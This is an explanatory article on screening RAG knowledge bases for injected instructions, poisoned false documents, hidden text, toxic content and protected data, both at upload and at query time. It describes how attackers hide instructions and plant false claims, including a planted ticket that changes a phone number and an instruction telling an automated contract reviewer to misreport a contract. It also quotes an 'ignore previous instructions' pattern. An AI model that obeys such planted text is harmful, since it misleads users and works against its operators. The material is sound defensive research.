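# Screening documents in advance and at query time in retrieval-augmented generation

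## How text enters a RAG system, and which checks can be done in advance

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question with the help of passages retrieved from a document store or the web. This can give the model access to a company's internal documents and to text written after its training, and replacing a document costs far less than retraining a model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search and Google's AI Overviews among RAG's real-world applications.

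A RAG system's answers depend on text that somebody else wrote. Some of that text may be harmful or false, and some may be fine in itself but not something the person asking has a right to read. Operators therefore screen the text, either offline or at runtime. Offline screening happens when a document arrives or changes, or during a later rescan, before any query needs it. Runtime screening happens while the system is answering a query and a person is waiting. Whether a check can run offline depends largely on what information it needs, as the following example of one question passing through a system shows.

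### One question at a help desk

Suppose a company sells network equipment and runs a help desk that answers customers and staff. Its knowledge base (the stored and indexed documents the system searches) holds product manuals, policy pages, old support tickets and a few personnel files that came in with a shared folder.

A RAG system does most of its text processing before anyone submits a query. A parser extracts plain text from each file, and a splitter cuts the text into passages, often called chunks, which are the units the system will later retrieve. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (often 768 or 1,024). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores the vectors.

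Then a customer types: "Can I return a router I have already opened?" The system embeds the question in the same manner and compares it with the stored passages. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, lightly adapted, the score of a document d for a query q is

score(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_T(d)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The k passages with the highest scores are the top-k; five and ten are common values in the experiments. The system joins these passages to the prompt, next to the customer's question, and the language model writes an answer from them: yes, within 30 days.

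*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from external sources to the delivered response into six stages. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides it into eleven modules to separate the steps that outsiders can reach from those they cannot. In the meta-model, the two most important boundaries are where outside documents enter the system and where retrieved passages join the prompt. An attacker may have written the outside documents, which then stay in storage. Once retrieved passages are in the prompt, their wording can steer the model directly. An attacker cannot directly access the cleaning and indexing steps between these boundaries, but can still affect them through the documents being processed.

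### Where untrusted text gets in

The most obvious way for text to enter a RAG system is through the knowledge base. An attacker does not need to break into the store to add text to it, because production systems continuously take in public wikis, forums, crawled web pages, user uploads and customer-support tickets (Pathak and Sharma, 2026, *Coverage Is Not Containment*). At the help desk, tickets are the weak spot because any customer can write one, and the company then indexes it alongside the official manuals.

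Live content is text that the system fetches or receives during a query and never indexes, such as a web page, an attachment or the output of a software tool. It has no saved verdict because it was never in the store. The review *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that filtering inputs and outputs is not enough on its own, partly because RAG systems constantly take in changing, possibly untrusted outside material.

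The last entry point is the user's query. A user can type manipulative instructions, or ask a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers together reveal a private document.

Researchers have not studied these routes evenly. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers deal mainly with material planted before retrieval, and 16 with the extraction of private knowledge. Only four of the 56 defence papers act mainly on the knowledge base itself. These counts measure research attention and are weak evidence of how often real attackers use each route. Still, there is a large gap between the amount of work on planting material before retrieval and the amount on defending the knowledge base, where checks would not keep the user waiting.

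### Four kinds of bad content

The word "bad" covers several problems here, and they call for different checks.

Injected instructions are commands placed in retrieved text to make the model act against its operator or user, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. For example, a support ticket might contain an instruction for any assistant that reads it to give customers a different phone number. A customer who later asks for the number can't see the instruction.

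Knowledge poisoning means adding documents with false claims to make a system produce a chosen answer. Unlike injected instructions, these claims contain no command. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planted text that leads a system to say HIV causes syphilis, when the right answer is AIDS. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose injection detectors, which examine documents one at a time and often rely on explicit instructions, become much less effective when the malicious text omits or paraphrases those instructions.

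Toxic text is abusive or otherwise unsafe language, such as a slur in a customer's ticket that the model might repeat in a summary. Filtering such passages is sensible but not enough. Nouyep and colleagues cite experiments in which adding retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the retrieved documents were safe.

Other documents contain data that only some users may see. A salary file in a shared folder can be accurate, inoffensive and free of hidden commands, and a payroll officer should be able to search it, but a customer should not. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge. The system may use it to support an answer but must not reveal more than a disclosure policy permits.

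### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) established false claims in the knowledge base as a research field. It assumes an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, and who can add a few texts to the knowledge base but cannot read the rest of it or query the language model. The attack works only if the retriever ranks a planted text among the top-k for that question and the model gives the attacker's answer when that text is in its prompt.

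They tested this on 100 questions from each of three public question sets, whose knowledge bases held about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The attacker planted five texts per question and had no access to the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the planted texts, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. These results are the source of the figure, repeated in later papers, that five crafted documents mislead an undefended system about nine times in ten.

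The set-up helps explain the number. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five. On average, planted texts made up 96%, 100% and 89% of the retrieved passages on the three sets (this share is called the poison fraction), so the model had almost no other text to weigh against the false claim. The result shows that a large knowledge base does not protect against the attack, because a planted text competes only with the few passages close to its question. It shows less about how a model handles a mix of good and bad evidence.

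Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, later reran the released planted texts against the full 2.7-million-passage set with a different retriever and different language models, and measured an attack success rate of 79% without defences. Other papers limited the attacker to one text per question, beginning with the CorruptRAG attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates between 61% and 91% under that limit. But their knowledge bases were tiny, with as few as 115 clean passages for 100 questions, so the planted documents had little competition for a place in the top-k. A single text is evidently sometimes enough, but those percentages should not be assumed to hold for a store of millions of passages.

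### The dividing rule

If a check's verdict v depends only on the document and whatever the system records about it, such as who supplied it and when, we can write the verdict as v(d), where d is the document together with those records. The check returns the same result at upload as it does during a query a month later, so the operator may as well run it once and store the verdict with the passage.

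Other checks have a verdict v(d, q, S, u, t), which may also depend on the query q, the set S of other passages retrieved alongside d, the user u, or the time t. These checks can't be finished until those values exist, so a check can be finished in advance only if its verdict has the form v(d).

A v(d) check cannot always run in advance. Live content may need only this check, but the system must run it during the query because it does not have the document until then.

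An operator who knows roughly what users will ask, such as a help desk, can test each new document against a few thousand sample questions at upload and store the outcome. This works against a document built to rank highly for many queries, but it can miss documents aimed at a single question. Pathak and Sharma tested a defence that holds 5,570 reference queries and rejects any document that would rank highly for too many of them. They then added ten documents aimed at one question, none of which stood out in that test. In a store of 100,000 documents, these took all of the top ten places, and the language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions, compared with none without the planted documents.

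More sophisticated analysis at upload did little to improve the defence. Pathak and Sharma trained classifiers to tell the planted groups from legitimate uploads on equally narrow topics. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate material, the best classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks, compared with about 1% for random guessing. A detector that could also see what users were asking caught all of them at the same setting. Reliable detection required information about the queries, which analysing the documents could not provide.

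In this preprint, the attacker knows the defence in detail. The formal limit is narrower than the title suggests, since it covers only decisions made from documents and reference queries. It does not cover checks on who supplied a document, which can run at upload. That is a reason to count the source as part of d.

Checks that compare stored documents with one another are a borderline case, because the verdict v(d, D) depends on both the document d and the rest of the knowledge base D. For example, the CleanBase method of Jin and colleagues looks for tight groups of suspiciously similar documents and adds no delay to queries. The operator can compute such a verdict in advance because it does not depend on the user or the question, but the next upload may change it.

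Many checks that fail the rule as a whole still contain a part that passes it. In symbols,

v(d, q, S, u, t) = g(h(d), q, S, u, t),

where h(d) is a summary of the document that the system computes once and stores, and g is the remaining step at query time. Retrieval itself works like this: the passage vectors are ready and waiting, and only the question needs a new one. How much the split saves depends on which half carries the expense. Edemacu and colleagues offer a case where it saves little. Their filter asks a small language model to answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then measures how densely words related to the question and that trial answer occur in the passage:

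density = (occurrences in d of words related to q or to the trial answer) / (number of different words in d).

The system could count the words in document d at upload, but it can't generate the trial answer, which takes most of the computation, until it receives query q.

### Five checks at the help desk

Applied to the company's own documents, the rule gives the following division of labour.

| Check | Verdict depends on | Work before any query | Work with each query |
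|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an uploaded file | d | Remove it | None |
| Password in an old ticket | d | Find and mask it | None |
| Salary file | d, u | Store a list of permitted readers | Look up the user on the list |
| Imperative sentence in a manual | d, q | Store a suspicion score | Weigh the score against the task |
| False refund policy | d, S, t | Record source and date; compare with stored policies | Compare with the other passages and the current date |

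The first two rows are easy because an operator can remove the text at upload. No customer question would justify displaying a working password, and text that human readers cannot see does not belong in the index. The salary file is nearly as easy, because the list of permitted readers is stored in advance and the system only has to look up the user in it at query time.

The manual is harder to screen. "Disconnect the power and hold the reset button for ten seconds" and the planted line about the telephone number are both commands, so grammar can't distinguish them. They differ in whom they address and whether following them serves the task at hand, and part of that is unknown until a user submits a query.

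Detectors both miss attacks and flag harmless text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows one case in which a user wants the ingredients of a biscuit recipe added to a grocery list, and the filter deletes harmless cooking steps as though they were an attack. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a simple word-based classifier gave an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, because people who discuss security use the same words as attackers. The two larger detectors in the same test also produced false positives, but this explanation applies only to the simple classifier.

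*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite error. Three detectors gave a politely worded injected instruction in an ordinary document scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003, where 1 would mean certain attack. It seems that a check on the document alone can catch crude attacks at upload, but that its score for an unobtrusive instruction, whether high or low, is best kept as one piece of evidence for later and not treated as final.

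The false refund policy is the hardest of the five. It could be a tidy page on the company wiki, posted from a genuine staff account, stating that customers cannot return opened goods. Nothing in its wording is suspicious. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, explicitly leave fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources outside the scope of the defences they test. Comparing the page with the official policy, either at upload or among the retrieved passages, would reveal that the two disagree but not which is right. When a company really does change its refund terms, the new, correct page contradicts all the others. The date helps if the system records it accurately, and so does knowing which department owns the policy, but beyond that somebody has to ask the department.

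### Recall, false positives and attack success

Three rates recur in the evidence on screening, and an example with small counts makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose the help desk has 10,000 passages, 20 of which are planted, five for each of four questions. A detector, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model, labels each passage acceptable or suspect.

Recall is the share of bad texts that the detector flags. If it flags 18 of the 20, recall is 90%, and the false negative rate is the remaining 10%. (Zou and colleagues use "recall" differently, for the share of planted texts that the retriever returns. In their tables a high value is good news for the attacker.)

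The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the detector flags. At a rate of 1%, the 9,980 acceptable passages here would produce about 100 false alarms. The staff would receive about 118 flagged passages, of which about 85% would be acceptable. At query time, the same calculation applies to each day's retrievals. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) equates a rate of 0.01% with one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals. In its setting, that meant fewer than ten alerts a day, few enough for people to review by hand.

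Attack success rate is the share of attacked queries on which the attacker gets the intended result. Recall is measured over texts rather than queries, so both rates can be high at once. Suppose that the two passages the detector missed belong to different questions, and that one surviving passage is enough to produce the attacker's intended answer, as the single-text attacks suggest it sometimes is. The attacker then succeeds on two of the four questions, so attack success is 50% even though recall is 90%.

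Most detectors give each text a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a text counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Even a detector that flags every passage has 100% recall. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold used. From those 12, a help desk could not estimate how many of its own manuals the defence would wrongly flag. Kumar and Sahaym's paper is unreviewed, and it follows an earlier version that a conference rejected and whose experimental numbers they have all withdrawn, but readers can check the count against the published evaluations.

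## Screening documents before they are indexed

A document uploaded to the help desk passes through eight steps before the system can retrieve it. Each step works on the previous step's output, so a mistake in reading the file affects every later check.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the source | The upload | Supplier, date, owner, permitted readers | Bad text from a genuine account |
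| Parse and render | The original file | Extracted text and, where needed, page images | Text that the parser drops or reorders |
| Compare the two versions | Extracted text and visible page | A list of differences | Anything in plain view |
| Normalise Unicode | Extracted text | The same text in standard characters | Attacks in ordinary characters |
| Remove hidden text | Text and list of differences | Text that a reader could see | Visible instructions |
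| Detect injected instructions | Cleaned text | A score for each passage | Unobtrusive wording, false claims |
| Redact secrets and personal data | Cleaned text | Text with placeholders | Unusual formats, text in images |
| Accept, quarantine or reject | All the findings | A stored verdict | Whatever the other steps missed |

### Recording the source

The operator has to record a document's source at upload, because the splitter then cuts the file into passages that do not show where they came from. The AWS guide *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* suggests asking who can edit the original, and points out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia page.

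An attacker can't improve this record by writing a better document, so it remains useful when classifiers fail, as they did in Pathak and Sharma's tests. It doesn't protect against a stolen staff account or an employee's mistake.

### When the parser and the reader get different text

An extractor, a program that pulls text out of files, reads the text stored inside a Word file, which can differ from what a person sees when they open it in Word. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) compared the text returned by ten widely used extractors with what Microsoft Office shows by default. Li found 19 places where at least one extractor returned text that a reader could not see, such as text in hidden slides and hidden spreadsheet rows, and another 12 where at least one extractor dropped text that a reader could see.

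Dropped text can do as much harm as added text. In one test file, the footer of a manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Extractors that read only the main body omit the footer, so the model replies that the manual gives no limit. Number formats can also cause errors. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 from a cell that Excel displayed as $1,000. Li gave three current language models the faulty text for four such files, and all three answered wrongly in every trial. They always answered correctly when given text from a clean version of each file, so a better language model is unlikely to solve the problem.

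The text extracted from a PDF can also differ from what the page shows. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 kinds of PDF with such mismatches, and each kind affected at least one of 16 PDF-processing programs. Only 11 of the 25 rely on hidden text, so deleting hidden text can't fix the rest. In those, a font may draw one word while the file's character table gives the parser another, or the parser may read columns in the wrong order. One of the programs tested, OpenDataLoader, advertises built-in filters for such mismatches. It blocked only three of the 11 kinds that rely on hidden text, and it let through examples from every other category.

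### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

The most thorough remedy is to index only what a reader could see. AWS describes doing this by converting each upload to PDF, turning the pages into images and reading the text from them with optical character recognition (OCR). This leaves out white text on a white background because it isn't visible in the images.

Rendering and OCR are slow. Liu and Ming measured an average of over 20 seconds per PDF, against under 0.3 seconds for a scanner that only inspects the file's structure. For 10,000 PDFs processed one at a time, that is more than 55 hours compared with less than one. In the same study, none of the 25 gaps worked on Google's Gemini web chat when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The web chat had apparently switched from page images to text extraction for the long file, possibly because processing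 images takes longer. An operator who screens offline has less reason to make that switch, since no user is waiting.

A sensible compromise is to scan the structure of every file and render only those that need it. Liu and Ming's scanner detected all 25 gaps, but they tested it on the files its rules were designed to catch. Its false-alarm rates are more informative. On 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, the rules for hidden text and for replaced text each flagged fewer than 0.5% of files, but the rule for font problems flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. A pipeline could reasonably quarantine PDFs flagged for hidden text, but it is better to render those flagged for font problems.

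Li's program Prism works out the visible text of Office files from the file format's display rules. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 12 seconds for rendering. Prism recovered the visible text from all 28 additional attack files that Li made. It also flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%), some of which did contain text outside the visible slide. However, the format does not set the reading order of text boxes, so nearly all presentations and about a fifth of Word files still need rendering. The fast check also missed text too small to read.

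A difference between the two versions is weak evidence of an attack. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which an audience does not see but many extractors read. Removing hidden text and keeping a record of it makes more sense than rejecting every file that contains it, which would block ordinary documents. The operator may want speaker notes in the index, so whether to remove them should be a deliberate choice.

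The note matters because the extracted text doesn't show which words were hidden on the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and put hidden instructions in a third of them. Meta's ready-made detector PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the attacks in the test set. A detector that used both the text and the file's structure caught 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%).

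That comparison exaggerates the value of structure. Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained the combined detector on files from the same generator, whereas PromptGuard had not been trained on those files. Detectors trained on structure alone did much worse. When they held one hiding method out of the training data, the combined detector ranked the attacked file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Structure seems to be useful evidence, but a detector trained on known tricks may not recognise a new one.

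### Cleaning web pages and Unicode

Web pages offer many places to put text that visitors won't notice. The page's code can mark a sentence as invisible or position it beyond the edge of the screen. It can also contain descriptions for screen readers, such as an image's alternative text. Sanitisation removes or disables these parts and keeps the visible text.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space, and many characters that look alike. Putting a zero-width character in the middle of a word leaves its appearance unchanged, but a filter searching for that word will no longer find it. Normalisation converts variant forms to standard ones and strips invisible characters, so it should run before any detector that depends on wording. However, the most common form, NFKC, turns a full-width Latin "a" into an ordinary one but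 leaves the identical-looking Cyrillic letter unchanged. Stripping zero-width characters can also cause misspellings in Persian and several Indian languages, where some of them are part of correct spelling.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how much these two steps help. Its corpus has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, each carrying an instruction in one of five ways and each paired with a harmless counterpart. For each query, the system retrieved passages and a language model answered. An automatic detector, which the researchers checked against human labels, then judged whether the model had followed the planted instruction. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

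| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Sanitisation cuts the first three attacks by about two-thirds but has no real effect on zero-width characters, while normalisation does the reverse. Averaging the better result in each row gives about 10%, a rough estimate of what the two would achieve together. The 4.7% in the last column is for "all defences", which includes a query-time rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, so it does not measure offline screening alone.

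Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds (3.1%) to a median response time of about one second. Processing the documents took 13 of those milliseconds, and a system can do that once at upload. Normalisation added 5 milliseconds (under 0.5%). Together, the two steps slightly worsened retrieval on clean pages. The score for how high the right passage ranks fell from 0.462 to 0.450, where 1 would mean it always came first. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

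Guo and Wei also tested sanitisation on 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages, where it reduced attack success from 22.7% to 12.0%. When attacks were adapted to the defences, it reduced success from 28.9% to 15.8%, a similar proportional reduction but a higher remaining risk. About half of the attacks that survived the defences were instructions in the visible body text. Another 31% used invisible or lookalike characters inside code samples. Normalisation can miss these characters, and a help desk for network equipment has many code samples.

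### Detecting injected instructions

Once the text is clean, a detector can look for instructions in it. Some of the text may be encoded so that neither a person nor a simple filter can read it. AWS suggests running a language identifier on each document. If its confidence is below a threshold such as 85%, a language model tries to decode the text, and a classifier checks the result. However, a short encoded string in a long English document may not lower the confidence enough to trigger decoding, while a harmless page of router settings may trigger it.

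To detect instructions written in plain language, an operator can use either a general language model or a small classifier built for the job, often called a guard. Guards are fast and cheap to run. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards on legal contracts, which are a hard case because legitimate contracts are full of commands. The researchers work at Ivo AI, and the contracts included 683 from a working contract-review system and 510 public ones. They planted nine kinds of instruction in 60 contracts from each collection. One told any automated reviewer to record that the contract contained no service commitments.

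Four of the guards flagged between 61% and 92% of the clean contracts in the company's collection, and two of those four also flagged every contract in the public collection. Others raised few false alarms but missed most attacks. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, no guard caught more than 38% of the planted instructions. Five fixed search patterns, written before the test from well-known attack phrases, caught 22% and flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts.

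The guards' main weakness was reacting more to wording than to purpose. Most gave much higher scores to a sentence that began with an order to ignore previous instructions, but scored harmful and harmless requests in the same style almost equally. The guards' ranking also changed when Heimann and colleagues changed the subject of the planted instructions from service levels to confidentiality. A help desk would have to test a guard on its own manuals, since good results on other documents may not carry over.

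Language models did much better. Heimann and colleagues asked two Anthropic models, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, whether each passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Haiku caught most attacks but also flagged at least 80% of harmless instructions addressed to software, such as a request to include the contract's date in every summary. Opus did not make that mistake but costs far more to run on every passage.

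They therefore combined the two in a cascade. Haiku reads everything, and Opus reads only what Haiku has flagged. If Haiku's recall is r₁ and Opus confirms a share r₂ of the attacks it receives, then

recall = r₁ × r₂ and cost per text = c₁ + p·c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two models and p is the share of texts that Haiku flags. False positives multiply in the same way as recall. The cascade can never catch an attack that Haiku misses, so the cheap model should lean towards flagging too much. Most documents are harmless, which keeps p small and the second model's bill low.

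The cascade caught 90.0% of the planted instructions with a false positive rate of 0.00%, and it cost 6.5 times less than using Opus alone. The second model added 0.02 cents per contract to the cost of Haiku. Using Haiku alone and accepting only its most confident verdicts caught 84.4%, with a false positive rate of 0.53%, and still flagged 65% of the harmless instructions addressed to software.

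The true false positive rate may be higher than the reported zero. The rates given for Haiku alone, 1.67% and 5.00%, match 1 and 3 contracts out of 60, but do not match any whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510. The language models therefore probably screened fewer clean contracts than the guards did. Zero false alarms in 60 contracts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The researchers also used their own attacks, and no attacker adjusted them to beat the cascade.

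Even so, the gap between the guards and the language models is large, which is a good reason to run the slower detector offline. Heimann and colleagues did not measure delay, but they note that it may matter more than cost when a person is waiting. Nobody is waiting when a document is uploaded, and the operator pays for screening once per document instead of once per retrieval.

### Why both the document and its passages need screening

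Some evidence is visible only in the whole document. Layout, hidden text and source records belong to the file, and an instruction may begin in one passage and end in the next. Redaction also works better before the document is split, because a phone number cut in two at a passage boundary no longer looks like a phone number, and a column of figures may not be recognizable as salaries without the heading two pages earlier.

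The language model will eventually receive passages rather than whole documents, and splitting a document can change how dangerous its text is. *Rag and Roll* (2024) observes that splitting can separate the words that get a planted document retrieved from the malicious text they were meant to deliver, which weakens the attack. Splitting can also create a risk. If a security manual quotes an attack under the heading "Never follow instructions like these", the quotation may end up in a passage without the heading. AWS warns that attackers can study how a splitter works and place their text accordingly.

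Detectors also have trouble with long texts. Heimann and colleagues tested them on planted instructions alone and then on the same instructions inside contract passages of 512 tokens (a few hundred words). One detector recognised three of four crude instructions on their own. When those three were inside contracts, it flagged only 2% of the documents, because the surrounding text made the instructions harder to detect. Splitting the text into very short pieces does not reliably solve the problem, because another detector raised many more false alarms on fragments of clean contracts shorter than about 100 tokens.

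Checking more pieces also means more chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of acceptable passages, and errors in different passages are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a clean document with n passages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The median contract in the study had 13 passages. At a false positive rate of 1% per passage, about 12% of documents that long would contain at least one false alarm. Quarantining single passages avoids holding back a whole document over one odd paragraph, but a clear attack in one passage is a good reason to check the rest of the document.

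The screening program and the index must use the same extracted text. Liu and Ming found that two parsers can return different words from the same PDF. If the operator screens the output of one parser and indexes the output of another, the system may retrieve text that no detector has checked.

### Redaction and quarantine

The help desk's old tickets contain customers' names, addresses and sometimes passwords. These details have to be redacted before the embedding model runs, because a vector made from the original text would still reflect them.

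AWS's *Protect sensitive data in RAG applications with Amazon Bedrock* describes a design, with sample code, that protects personal data by passing documents through two scanners in series. Every five minutes, a scheduled program looks for new files and sends them to Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service. Comprehend finds items such as names, phone numbers and bank details, and replaces each with a placeholder that gives its type, such as NAME. These placeholders hide the data as well as asterisks would, but they are better for retrieval because asterisks would put the same meaningless characters in many unrelated documents.

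A different service, Amazon Macie, then searches the redacted copies for anything Comprehend missed. According to AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock*, a file with a finding of severity 3 or above goes to a quarantine folder, where authorised staff review it. Files below that level go to the folder that the system indexes, so the index can include files with minor findings.

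The second scan helps only to the extent that the two services miss different things, and neither guide reports how much personal data gets past both. The design handles only text, so a photographed passport needs a separate process. AWS says its example does not cover every type of personal data, and that the formats of items such as dates of birth vary widely. Passwords are even harder to detect because they have no fixed format, so a scanner may have to rely on nearby words such as "login".

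The list of permitted readers has to protect the salary file, because redaction would remove names and amounts that the payroll officer needs.

The other checks can lead to the same three outcomes. The operator can reject files it has no reason to want, such as a ticket that contains only an attack, and quarantine files with a strong but uncertain finding. It can index the rest with their scores and source records attached, for use at query time and in later rescans. Reviewers need to see the extracted text next to the rendered page, since the page alone may look normal. They also need a manageable queue. Heimann and colleagues would rather alert a human lawyer than block a contract automatically, but they warn that frequent false alarms wear down the reviewer's attention.

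### False documents that look normal

All of these steps check for something that should not be in the file, so they can miss a false document that contains nothing unusual. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), which introduces an attack spread across several documents, notes that planted texts can be easy to identify when they have unnatural phrasing, excessive repetition or openly adversarial claims. An attacker can avoid all three by writing normally.

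Fluency filters usually measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. The filter can catch strings of odd words that someone has optimised to rank highly in a search. A false document written by a language model consists largely of words that language models find likely, so its perplexity is low. The filter may sooner flag a genuine parts list.

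Exact-duplicate removal computes a fingerprint of each text and discards repeats, but changing one word changes the fingerprint. An attacker can therefore get past it by asking a language model for five differently worded versions of the same false claim.

Injection detectors also miss many of these documents. Jin and colleagues tested two detectors on planted texts from the PoisonedRAG attack. DataSentinel missed 97% to 98% of them on average. PromptGuard missed 36% to 45% and wrongly flagged 28% of the good documents, which is far too many for a large knowledge base.

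CleanBase relies on the fact that five versions of one claim still have similar meanings. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours, then keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It flags as malicious any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. CleanBase missed 6% of the planted texts when the attacker had no access to the retriever. On one question set, removing the flagged documents reduced attack success from 97% to 6%.

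The method was less effective against attackers who used the retriever to refine each text separately. It missed 34% of these texts on average, and in the worst case attack success fell only from 91% to 73%. A single planted document with no close neighbours cannot form a group. Jin and colleagues argue that using fewer or less similar documents weakens the attack. This is true on average, but the single-text attacks show that one document is sometimes enough.

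CleanBase wrongly flagged about 2% of good documents, or some 48,000 in a store of 2.7 million. This did little harm in the tests because other documents contained the same facts. A help desk, however, may have only one page on a given router. It may also have three nearly identical editions of a manual, which are the sort of group the method would flag.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, says that well-disguised false documents are extremely difficult to stop with rules or anomaly detection, partly because language models have difficulty distinguishing false statements in their context from real knowledge. A more basic obstacle is that the wording of a claim may not show whether it is true. In the help desk example, a claim that customers have 14 days to return a router reads as naturally as a claim that they have 30, so a detector given only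 the sentence cannot tell which is correct. If the official policy doesn't cover the return period, the source record may be the only evidence available before someone asks the question.

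## Using stored scores, source ratings and permissions at query time

The scores, source records and reader lists saved with each passage offer protection only when the system uses them to decide which passages to give the language model. This takes little computation, because the system looks up a few stored values for each candidate passage instead of rerunning the original checks.

A stored result can act as a hard filter, a weight or a label. A hard filter excludes a passage no matter how relevant it is, so a customer's search never returns the salary file. A weight moves a passage up or down the ranking, which is useful for a customer's ticket that may be right but should be trusted less than the manual. A label doesn't change the ranking but is passed with the passage to a later step. For example, if the injection detector gave a middling score to the reset instructions in a router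 manual, the system can send the passage and its score to a slower detector that also receives the customer's question.

These forms fail in different ways. A filter that wrongly excludes the only page on a router leaves every question about that router unanswered. A weight keeps the page available, but a malicious passage can still rank at the top if its relevance outweighs its penalty. A label has no effect if the next step doesn't use it.

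### A safety score inside the retriever

In *ShieldRAG* (2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues describe a retriever that judges safety as well as relevance. One encoder turns the query q and the document d into vectors h_q and h_d, from which the system computes

u(q, d) = ⟨h_q, h_d⟩ and s(d) = σ(g(h_d)).

Here u is relevance, and the angle brackets stand for a matching function such as the inner product. The safety score s comes from a small neural network g, whose output the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The system ranks documents by

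S(q, d) = u(q, d) + λ·s(d),

where λ sets how much safety counts. It also discards documents outright when their safety score is bad enough, so the same stored number serves as both a weight and a filter.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score s means safe or toxic. Its training formula labels safe documents 1, so a high s means safe, but the live system it describes discards documents whose s exceeds a toxicity threshold. Below, a high s means safe, and the system discards documents with a low s.

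Because s(d) depends only on the document's vector, the system can store it at indexing as one extra number. If u is an inner product, the search can even include the score without a separate step. Adding s(d) to the end of the document's vector and λ to the end of the query's vector gives

⟨(h_q, λ), (h_d, s(d))⟩ = ⟨h_q, h_d⟩ + λ·s(d).

An ordinary vector search then ranks the whole store by the combined score, and the operator can change λ without touching the index.

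Labelled examples of toxic text are scarce, so Yang and colleagues generated more. They started with a public labelled set and had GPT-4o rewrite its toxic texts as harmless ones. They used the resulting pairs to train a smaller model to produce toxic examples, and trained the safety scorer to recognise them. They then trained the two models in turns, the generator to make harder examples and the scorer to catch those too. During the retriever's training, a penalty kept its rankings close to the original ones, so that training on toxicity would not make it worse at ranking documents by relevance.

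They tested the result with poisoned documents making up 0.05% of the knowledge base. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned a poisoned passage, or a correct one, in the top five. Natural Questions is a set of ordinary search questions, and ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups.

| | Natural Questions: poisoned | Natural Questions: correct | ToxiGen: poisoned | ToxiGen: correct |
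|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.70 | – | 51.02 |
| Attack, no defence | 87.13 | 5.94 | 53.65 | 47.81 |
| TrustRAG | 38.61 | 11.88 | 37.03 | 51.31 |
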